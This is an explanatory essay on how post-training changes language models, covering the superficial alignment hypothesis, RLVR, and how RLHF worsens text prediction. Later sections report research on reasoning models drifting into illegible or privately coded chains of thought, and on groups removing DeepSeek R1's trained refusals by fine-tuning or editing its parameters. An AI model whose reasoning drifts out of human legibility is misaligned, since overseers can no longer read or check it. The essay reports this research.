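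Further gains required much longer programs. The larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. This was about 275 times as long as the program that scored 6.2 points lower, and even the longest programs added little more. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so the program amounts to a replacement set of parameters, which is not a superficial change.

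To see what pretraining contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to networks with random parameters. A random version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached only 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pretrained one. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as writing only in lower case, the random version reached 26.6 per cent and the pretrained one 68.5 per cent.

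Post-training mainly reduced the information needed to get a good score. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, and about 25 million bits on IFEval. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped, so the length needed fell by a factor of about 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K.

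Every measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. For the 4,358-bit program, this can only help the hypothesis, since the true minimum can't be higher. But the gap between two upper bounds may be larger or smaller than the gap between the true minimums. The 1.1 per cent for a random network means that these methods failed to train it, but a short program might still be able to do the task without a pretrained model.

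Vergara-Browne and colleagues note another problem with the post-training result, which is that both models' post-training data included material from GSM8K and IFEval. The models may need so little extra information partly because they had already been trained on these tasks. To separate this effect from that of post-training in general, the team also tested the models on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mid-training, which came between the pretrained and post-trained versions, may also explain part of the reduction.

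### Objections

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a model needs far fewer examples to learn a style than to learn to answer correctly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of GSM8K solutions and used GPT-4o to classify the model's mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling through thousands of examples. Across several tasks and models, the score rose as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the examples multiplied the score by roughly the same factor.

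They also compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA prompt for such comparisons, it chose the LIMA model's 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24 per cent of the time. This weakens the older evidence, because LIMA and URIAL both relied on preferences or grades of this kind. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, similarly criticises LIMA for its lack of benchmark tests.

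Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score is now part of the definition. A task may need little information to reach 70 per cent and an enormous amount to reach 95, so slow improvement with more examples doesn't contradict the hypothesis. This is fair, but the claim is now weaker. The 2023 version was that models get their abilities "almost entirely" from pretraining and that a few examples would be sufficient. The 2026 version is that many tasks need little information to reach a fairly high score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length or a score that would count as superficial. Programs of several megabytes or gigabytes are compatible with the new version but hard to reconcile with the old one.

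Raghavendra and colleagues also tested models on new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. One was direct, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, and a version already fine-tuned on older facts to reason in steps answered 71 per cent. Both models had the new fact in the prompt, so they differed in how well they used it. Unfamiliarity with the question format may explain some of the gap, but a base model that was also fine-tuned on the direct questions reached only 51 per cent.

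This experiment does not rule out the elicitation view that the base model already had the habit of reasoning in steps and that fine-tuning brought it out. But it shows that what a refined model can later learn and use may differ a good deal from what its base model can.

Lambert's objection is unusual because he believes in elicitation himself. His *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025) compares a language model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain more from months of work on aerodynamics than a new chassis usually brings. His group raised the OLMoE model's average test score from 35 to 48 by changing its post-training and leaving most of its pretraining alone.

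He rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because of the word "superficial" and the emphasis on style. Through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a base model can learn to write out long chains of thought and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which he sees as much more than a change in tone. But he thinks the training reinforces behaviour already latent in the pretraining data. His evidence is that a few thousand problems with rewards can improve a model more than millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if the model had to learn the mathematics from scratch.

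Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the criticism in Lambert's textbook like that of Raghavendra and colleagues. They reply that Lambert expects a model that has an ability to reach its best score quickly, which their own definition doesn't require. That removes most of the disagreement, since Lambert too thinks that refinement draws on what pretraining supplied. Lambert himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. He says it is often safer to assume that the model met the skill in pretraining. This assumption can't be used to test the hypothesis, because it counts every unclear case in the hypothesis's favour, though it may be sensible advice for an engineer.

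Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" narrowly enough to test. The last layer of a language model turns the network's final internal state into a score for each token. They froze everything before that layer in the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only a correction to the layer itself, to match Llama 2 Chat's token probabilities as closely as possible. The corrected model could favour different tokens, but its earlier layers processed any given text exactly as before.

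This correction was enough to remove every unsafe or toxic answer in the tests. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 3.7 to 14 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the chat version. Averaged over two model sizes, it recovered 58 per cent of the chat versions' gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of their gain in truthfulness.

One of their examples shows the part it missed. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. The corrected model laid out the steps like the chat model and found the right subtotals of \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves reasoning, though a single addition error could be chance.

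Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to count only the last layer as superficial. When they tried the method on Olmo 3, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The layer holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so changes to it take up a lot of space, and a much shorter prompt can do better. This is a good argument against Chen and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't undermine their finding that, in Llama 2, no re-ranking of tokens they could train reproduced everything refinement achieved, which suggests that something earlier in the network had changed.

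### Whether few bits means nothing new

Suppose a computer holds a chess program and a translation program, and a one-bit setting decides which of them runs. Changing the setting turns a translator into a chess player by adding a single bit of information, although both programs were already on the disk. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a claim about what pretraining has already stored in the model, so it can be true even if refinement changes what the model does.

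Chen and colleagues stopped Llama 2 from giving unsafe answers on their tests without altering its internal processing. By their definition this change is superficial, but it could decide whether a company releases the model. A short program can greatly change which tasks a model performs reliably, and the program's length doesn't measure the size of that change.

Program length also doesn't measure how much computing a program does. A few pages of code can in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end, although no computer could ever finish the search. Chess is therefore a simple task by the definition above, even without a language model, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on running time. They also count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Morris and colleagues trained only 26 bytes, but reinforcement learning had to find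 the right ones by trying out answers and checking them.

This matters most for RLVR. A program that invents equations, checks the answers and trains the model on the results could fit in a few kilobytes and run for months. Even if the model ended up with methods that its base would never have produced, by the definition, the training would still amount to only a few kilobytes. Combining old skills raises the same problem. A child who knows only the times tables can't multiply two four-digit numbers until someone supplies the instructions for long multiplication, even though those instructions take up only a few lines.

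Adding many bits of information to a model doesn't prove that it has changed in kind, either. Training it on a telephone directory would add megabytes of information but no new ability beyond looking up numbers. To find out whether refinement produces new solutions, researchers have to give the base model many attempts at the same problem and check whether any is correct, a test called pass@k. Whether the network works in a new way is a separate question. The changes fine-tuning makes to its parameters are often small, but that doesn't settle the question, because a single bit can turn a translator into a chess player.

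## The view that refinement makes a different kind of system

Both views so far treat pretraining as the stage that decides what a model is. Other writers think the later stages decide it, because those stages train the network for something other than prediction. Boris the Brave's blog post *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) gives reinforcement learning as the biggest reason to drop the term, since pretraining alone produces relatively weak models.

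Downes (2026), who runs a newsletter on learning and technology, relays a chess analogy from Garrin McGoldrick. One program is trained on grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another is trained partly on games it generated itself and outputs the move with the best chance of winning. McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor, even though it also outputs a next move. A model trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) resembles the second program, because RLVR scores whole answers and does not have the model predict the next token of an existing text.

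A defender of the predictor view can reply that the second program predicts what a perfect player would do, which is roughly how Shanahan handles reinforcement learning. But by the same reasoning, a thermostat predicts what a perfect thermostat would do, so the reply explains little. It is more useful to compare how the two programs play, which would differ wherever the usual grandmaster move isn't the best one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) recalls a famous example from AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from human games and then from playing against itself. Its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol was highly effective, but almost no professional would have played it. AlphaGo isn't a language model, but it shows that rewards can move a system well away from the human examples it started with.

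### How a thing's function can change

Grzankowski and colleagues build a philosophical argument on the same idea. They hold that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and that this can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children began playing with it. The manufacturer then added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy, so it is now a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. But Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has reworked the basic product for that purpose, so they conclude that it is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate well.

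Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner before its makers reformulated it as a toy. Developers similarly rework a language model to answer questions and give advice, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Defenders of the predictor view will find this argument hard to dismiss because it uses their own reasoning. They call a base model a predictor, rather than just a number cruncher, because developers adjusted its numbers to make it predict tokens. Developers later adjusted the same numbers to make it answer questions, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer.

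It is less clear what counts as redesign. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining. If the loss determines a model's function, the model is still a predictor after SFT, and only a method like RLHF makes it something else. If the developers' purpose determines it, both SFT and pretraining count as making an assistant, since companies pretrain models in order to build assistants. On that reading, the base model was never just a predictor, and refinement hasn't changed its function. Grzankowski and colleagues appeal to both the training objective and the developers' purpose without choosing between them.

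The account also makes function depend on history. If one network got its parameters through rewards and another got identical parameters by predicting text, the two would respond to every prompt in the same way, but on this account they could have different functions. That will be hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Shanahan that what a finished model is matters more than how it was made.

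#### Whether a little reshaping is enough

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, calls RLVR a small change to the model, though one that companies value highly. A commenter asks why companies would use so much computation on such an inefficient method. Byrnes answers that the only other known way to get the same change is to copy it from a model that already has it, which can't produce a model better than the best existing one.

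Byrnes compares RLVR with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human chess and Go knowledge in 72-hour training runs. He thinks RLVR has built nothing like that inside a language model, which absorbs human knowledge in pretraining and then gets a few adjustments. His evidence is that people can still read the chains of thought, whereas a teenager who starts number theory and becomes a research mathematician years later writes notes that her younger self couldn't follow. One commenter objects that readable text can accompany heavily changed processing, just as mathematicians describe in ordinary terms an insight that didn't come to them in words. Byrnes replies that a model could have some new internal concepts and still write legibly, but that RLVR can't have transformed it completely.

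Another commenter suggests that the small amount of information RLVR adds may determine how a model reasons and what its goals are. Byrnes broadly agrees, but says pretraining also contributes to the goals.

The size of the change hardly matters to the function argument. Adding colours and moulds turned a cleaning product into a toy while barely changing the dough. But this also means we can infer almost nothing about how much of a model is new from the fact that it has a new function.

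#### Whether the old function goes away

Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that language models are more than predictors, so a model can have a new function as well as the old one. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument, goes further and describes prediction as a capacity the model has and can use, not as what the model is. She gave GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, the prompt "who was the president in 1880 answer in iambic pentameter". It continued with an invented history of a Mrs Taylor and her letters, whereas a modern chatbot tries to write the verse.

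She concludes from this that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see comes from work done after pretraining. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-2 is poor even at prediction, as she admits, and much better base models given the URIAL prompt answered requests nearly as well as, or better than, their chat versions. Researchers can directly measure how much predictive skill remains after refinement.

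#### Whether a new function brings a new ability

WD-40 can lubricate a hinge whether or not that is its function. Similarly, a base model given the URIAL prompt answers questions although nobody has retrained it to do so. So someone who thinks refinement only elicits existing abilities can fully accept the function argument.

A new training goal can still make an ability much easier to acquire. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied the simple task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Their training text mixed short answers with a smaller number of long ones that showed the working. When long answers were rare, models trained only on next-token prediction needed extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. Reinforcement learning afterwards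 enabled the models to solve it, and their answers grew longer during this training. The researchers proved that a simplified kind of model learns the task efficiently through these two stages, as long as the share of long answers doesn't shrink exponentially with the length of the string.

In this case, changing the training goal achieved what further training on prediction could not practically achieve. But it relied on worked solutions already in the pretraining text, so the result also fits the view that refinement only elicits abilities the model already has.

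### What talk of tokens leaves out

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model a "predictor" leaves out things worth explaining. They compare the term with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which George Williams introduced and Richard Dawkins made famous, and which treats genes as the only units on which natural selection acts. Selfish genetic elements are a problem for that view. These stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves, even when the copies disrupt the rest of the genome. Selection favours these elements but also favours genomes that keep working, and a biologist who looks only at genes misses the selection on genomes.

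The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose dealings with the world determine which copies survive. Genes are replicators and organisms are typical interactors. In the analogy with language models, tokens are the parts, like genes, and sentences are the working wholes, like organisms. A model assembles an answer by predicting one token at a time, but that doesn't explain why the tokens fit together as an answer. Grzankowski and colleagues say that explaining this requires looking at the network of associations between tokens that the model has learned, which lets it use many earlier tokens at once and not just the last one.

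They add that reinforcement learning and natural selection have the same mathematical form. Suppose a learner picks among several responses at random and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward it earns. If $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward over all responses, then on average each small step changes the probability by

$$\Delta p_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

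If $p_i$ is the share of a population with some trait and $r_i$ is that trait's fitness, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. Responses that do better than average become more likely, and those that do worse become less likely.

The equation is hard to use as evidence that rewards create something new. As in the reweighting formula for RLVR, a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, so selection can only spread responses that already occur. In biology, mutation supplies new variants, but a language model has to produce them by sampling. Experiments would have to show how far sampling can take a model beyond the responses it already tends to give.

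Using the analogy to argue that refinement makes a different kind of system has a more basic problem. A model learns the associations that make sentences coherent mostly during pretraining, when it receives no reward and learns from the token that actually came next. So if the argument succeeds, it also succeeds for base models.

### A predictor by training

Scott Alexander came to the dispute through the replies to Piper. Her commenters accepted that companies add fine-tuning and RLHF, but said these are only extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, argues that this objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does as a result. He doesn't defend the importance of the layers.

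Alexander starts with people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and gave those brains ways of learning from experience. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most important of these is to predict what the senses will detect next and adjust the brain's connections when the prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", an example that Alexander admits is oversimplified. Yet a person doing a sum is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or what they will see next.

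Language models have a similar history, in which AI companies play the role of evolution and next-token prediction plays the role of predictive coding. Alexander argues that the processes this training produces need not resemble guessing words, just as arithmetic does not resemble reproduction. Researchers at Anthropic found that even for the purely predictive task of deciding where a line of text should break, Claude tracks its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space.

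Hussain, Mata and Wulff make a related complaint about "Justaism" in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They argue that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor usually don't name the capacity it supposedly lacks, or show that it lacks it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that Alexander's post leaves open whether language models are intelligent.

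Alexander's argument works, but it applies equally to an unrefined model, whose internal processes are also products of prediction training and needn't resemble prediction. He avoids the commenters' objection by making the layers irrelevant, so his argument doesn't support the view that refinement changes what a model is.

Alexander's reasoning is also a problem for Piper's replacement for the slogan, that chatbots are machines for finding the response their creators will most approve of. That too describes what training selected for. Alexander mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolved to promote reproduction. Similarly, training a model for approval doesn't guarantee that its internal processes are about approval.

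Lin stresses that SFT and RLHF change the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it is misleading to picture refinement as a layer over an untouched core. His example is political censorship in DeepSeek R1. The official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a developer can remove these without retraining the model. But training also put some of the censorship into the parameters. Independent groups have removed much of this censorship, either by fine-tuning the model on factual answers or by editing the parameters most closely tied to refusals, and they report that the model's reasoning stayed largely intact. This suggests that refinement does change the model itself, but that the change is partly separable from the rest of the model and is neither a removable layer nor a wholly new system.

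### Different behaviour at the same loss

The predictor view takes for granted that a model's success at prediction says most of what there is to know about it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that it leaves a great deal open. The reason is in the loss itself. Averaged over all possible texts, it is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\big(-\log q(x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often a text occurs and $q(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. A text that never occurs has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing. Two models can therefore both predict perfectly and still respond differently to an opening that never appears in the data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data can't single out one model.

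They demonstrated this with an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Each string obeys two rules. The first is that it has as many a's as b's, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a small network on such strings, then gave it openings that break the second rule, like "abaa". It could still obey the first rule by adding two b's. Across 20 training runs, the network balanced the letters an average of 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with zero before training. Nothing in the loss rewarded this, so they attributed it to the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

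They then trained two more versions with an extra term in the loss, one with examples that encouraged this behaviour and one with examples that undermined it. All three networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they differed widely in how often they followed the first rule on the strange strings. The extra term is itself a small refinement, and it changed what the network did without making it a better or worse predictor of the language.

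In real text, almost any opening might turn up somewhere, so Reizinger and colleagues consider models whose loss is only nearly perfect. They study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one simplified kind of text, they prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to perfect prediction and still lack this ability. Their proof changes the model's answers only on long prompts containing such examples, which are extremely rare. Suppose these prompts make up one document in a million and the changed answers add 5 to the loss on each. The average loss per document rises by only 0.000005, but the model gets every one of those prompts wrong.

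This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem that good next-token prediction produces long coherent passages. Their tests start from the openings of real documents, whereas the differences here appear on openings that are rare or absent in the training text. A chatbot may well receive more such openings than a base model, since people ask it for things that few documents contain.

Models that make the same predictions can also respond differently to later training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small network in a larger one that made the same predictions. Further training moved the larger network towards a different solution without changing its pretraining loss, and after fine-tuning the two differed by 10 per cent in accuracy on a new task.

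The proof rules out the inference that a refined model must do the same things as its base because it predicts text equally well. It doesn't show how often the two behave differently in commercial models, and the experiments are small. The proof also applies to differences between two base models, so it doesn't show that refinement makes a new kind of system.

### The model and the deployed system

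People usually use the network inside a harness, often with filters on the output. Lin thinks many claims about what "the AI" can do go wrong because they confuse the network with the product. He accepts that current language models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but he calls it a misconception to treat that as a full account of the systems built on them. When the harness keeps carrying out the model's requests and returning the results, the whole loop can make decisions and act on them.

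GeneGPT, for example, gives Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, access to online genetics databases. "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not", Lin writes. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those other models weren't all Codex, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the tools alone. A test on questions about recent facts measured the effect of added information more directly by comparing GPT-4 with and without search results in its prompt. The search results raised its accuracy by between 32.6 and 49 per cent.

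Tools can also turn a prediction into an act. Byrnes imagines a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. On a screen, that remark is only a plausible sentence, but if the model were connected to something that carries out what it writes, the same remark would lead to the coat being put on. By the reasoning of Grzankowski and colleagues, the whole device might then have a new function even though no one has retrained the network.

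Lin therefore wants evaluations to state the prompts, decoding settings, tools and memory under which a system shows an ability. That is sensible advice for buyers and regulators, but it leaves unclear where the system ends. He cites a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. In a later trial, doctors and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. The doctors reached 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The "system" that improved included a doctor, so its score is little evidence of what refinement had done to the network.

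To find that out, researchers have to change only the training and keep the surrounding software the same. Lin proposes applying or removing fine-tuning while leaving the external filters alone, then seeing which behaviours change.

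## How far a refined model still predicts text

One way to test the predictor view is to check whether a refined model's probabilities match what comes next in text. When a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent of those days. Likewise, tokens to which a language model gives a probability of 0.7 should come next about 70 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this calibration, and it isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but useless. A good predictor also has to give high probabilities to the outcomes that actually occur.

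Even base models only partly match the statistics of their training text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the probabilities given by Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from the text they had trained on. If the opening "at the end of the" occurs 1,000 times in that text and "day" follows 300 times, a model that matches the counts gives "day" a probability of 0.3. For 20 per cent of the openings in the sample, the models' probabilities were almost identical to the counts. For the rest, the gap varied widely, though it generally shrank with larger models and more training.

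A model that matched the counts in its training data perfectly would be undesirable. Most openings of 20 tokens or more occur only once in that data, so the model would recite the one document that contains each. Researchers therefore usually test prediction on text outside the training data and report the perplexity (lower is better).

### From a prediction to a policy

Suppose that 60 per cent of documents containing "She made herself a cup of" continue with "tea" and 40 per cent with "coffee". The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives these words exactly those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text in which "tea" follows 80 per cent of the time raises the best probability for "tea" to 0.8. The text is different, but it still determines that 0.8 is correct and 0.7 is wrong.

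Reinforcement learning removes that standard. Let $p$ be the probability of "tea", and let $r_t$ and $r_c$ be the rewards for the two words. The expected reward is

$$p\,r_t + (1-p)\,r_c$$

This expected reward is linear in $p$, so if "tea" earns even slightly more than "coffee", the best value of $p$ is 1. $p$ is now part of a policy and no longer estimates how often anything happens, so it can't be checked against existing documents. A penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps $p$ below 1, as the reweighting formula shows, but $p$ is still not an estimate.

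This raises the model's loss on ordinary text. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average loss at this position is 0.673 and the perplexity 1.96. If training has pushed the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss rises to 1.229 and the perplexity to 3.42. The model still ranks the words in the right order, but its loss is much higher on the 40 per cent of documents that mention coffee.

### What human feedback did to prediction

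Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether this happens in practice. They measured the perplexity of base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, and of versions refined by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on nine collections of text. These included Wikipedia, scientific papers, BBC news published after the models were developed, and conversations between people and chatbots.

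The refined models did worse than their base models on all nine. This is unsurprising for Wikipedia, since training didn't reward the models for writing like an encyclopedia. But they also did worse on the chat data, which closely resembles what developers use to train such models. If a refined model is equivalent to a base model trained on extra text by users and raters, as Shanahan suggests, we would expect it to do better there.

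Overconfidence alone could produce this result. In the tea example, a developer could undo the damage by flattening the probabilities, without teaching the model anything. To rule out this explanation, Li and colleagues ran a test that uses only the order of the probabilities. The model had to predict the last word of a story passage, and they counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.62 before refinement to 9.99 after it for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refinement had therefore damaged the models' ranking of tokens as well as their calibration.

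Li and colleagues then trained both the base and refined models further on text from each collection. The refined models still did worse. They conclude only that the lost skill is not trivial to recover. The experiment doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because longer retraining might have closed the gap.

The comparison also can't show how much of the loss came from the rewards, because Llama 2 Chat went through SFT before RLHF. Zhou and colleagues had already found that SFT on 1,000 examples made a model worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers. Training on a narrow selection of text can harm prediction of other text even when the target is still the next token.

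### Anchor spans

The refined models were much better at predicting their own writing, giving the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and text by people. On text by people, the refined models were slightly less certain than the base models. The refined models' high probabilities on their own text are not evidence of good calibration, because any model is automatically calibrated on text sampled from its own probabilities.

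Such confidence makes a model's answers less varied. Li and colleagues gave each model 80 prompts, collected 100 answers to each, and measured what share of the four-token sequences in them were distinct. With the same sampling settings, the share was 81 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 44 per cent for its refined version.

The variety that remained in the refined model's answers was also unevenly spread. Li and colleagues restricted the base model to its more likely tokens until the two models produced about equally varied text, then aligned the 100 answers to each prompt with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. In the refined model's answers to a question about Python and JavaScript, several long phrases appeared word for word and in the same order in nearly every answer, with more varied text between them. Li and colleagues call these phrases "anchor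 spans" and define them as stretches of at least 30 characters that occur at the same point in at least 20 per cent of the answers. The base model's answers had no such pattern. On average, the refined model's most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt.

Li and colleagues think the anchors, familiar phrases that the model keeps returning to, help it write long answers. A base model can become incoherent after one odd token, because it has learned that almost anything may follow almost anything. Returning to familiar phrases makes it easier for a model to predict what comes next. Li and colleagues also argue that any model of fixed size must trade skill as an agent against skill at predicting text, since an agent has to make its own future predictable while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in human text.

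The evidence for a trade-off in these models is good, but the argument that it is unavoidable is weaker. A network could in principle make uncertain predictions when it processes a news story and confident ones when it answers a question, since the context usually shows which task it is doing. Experiments are needed to show whether a network has the capacity to do both well, and Li and colleagues studied only a few models and one kind of refinement.

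They also found that the base model was better at predicting the refined model's text than the refined model was at predicting the base model's. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that, for most tokens a chat model writes, the base model ranks the same token first. The refined model seems to produce only a small part of what the base model can write, and to have become worse at predicting the rest.

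### Reasoning models and language drift

Llama 2 and OLMo predate the reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The evidence on these newer models is less direct, and much of it concerns the strange language in some of their chains of thought. The Alignment Forum post *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* reports that DeepSeek R1 sometimes writes text that people can't follow, especially late in a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from, almost never does.

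Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical account of why this can happen. They measure a model's drift from human language as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ gives the probability with which people would write each chain of thought and answer to the prompt $x$, and $\pi$ gives the model's. This quantity is the part of the model's loss on human text that a perfect predictor would avoid, so more drift means worse prediction.

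Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift from human wording, because the reward depends only on the final answer. A model trained to solve equations could replace "subtract 7 from both sides" with a private code and lose no reward as long as it still ended with "x = 6". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does set a limit, because a model that switches to a private code does worse on the human-worded examples it has to reproduce.

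The limit for SFT may be too weak to matter in practice. The proof assumes that every possible text has some chance of appearing among the examples. Suppose one text makes up a millionth of them and the total loss can't exceed 10. The model's probability for that text then can't fall below $e^{-10{,}000{,}000}$, which is so small that the limit offers little protection. The RLVR theorem shows that rewards can rise with any amount of drift, but not that training will produce that drift. It also leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

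Another of Sullivan and Koller's theorems states that a cap on drift always caps the reward. Their definition of drift covers being right more often than people as well as odd wording, so the theorem does not imply that the best reasoners must become unreadable. If people answer certain problems correctly 80 per cent of the time, a model that is correct 99 per cent of the time has a drift of at least 0.43, and one that is correct 99.9 per cent of the time has a drift of at least 0.88, even if both write plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come from the answers alone, but they argue that if a model gave correct answers after humanlike but mistaken working, its words would have changed their meaning.

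In their experiments, drift was greater under RLVR than under SFT when the task was new to the model and training could not simply draw out a method it already had. Separate training runs that used the same starting model and data also developed different language habits. In one example, a small Llama model trained on grade-school problems confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

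These findings suggest that the pattern continues in reasoning models and may be stronger there, but they are no substitute for measuring perplexity before and after training. Some drift may be useful. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that removing illegible passages from a chain of thought considerably lowers performance, and that DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages made its model's output easier to read but made the model worse at its tasks.

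### When prediction earns the reward

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict, since a developer can reward it for predicting well. Some teams now do this with agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. They hope that an agent will choose better actions if it can predict their results.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested that hope in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already refined model, and ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. They trained the model to predict the next description of the situation from the current one and an action. One version earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the true outcome. Another was trained to predict the outcome of a different action, so it learned wrong predictions. A control version was rewarded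 by coin toss.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

These figures are for games in which the model could choose from a list of permitted actions. Training on wrong outcomes made the model much worse at prediction than it was at the start, but it solved tasks three times as often. Without the list, the version trained on true outcomes succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts, compared with between 14 and 15 per cent for the other two trained versions.

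Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions compared more possible actions before choosing and got stuck in fewer loops. In the game with the list, the share of steps spent repeating a cycle fell from 24.7 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent after the coin-toss training. The share of steps in which the model failed to carry out any action fell from 63 to under 20 per cent. Much of the gain therefore probably came from better habits in choosing and carrying out actions.

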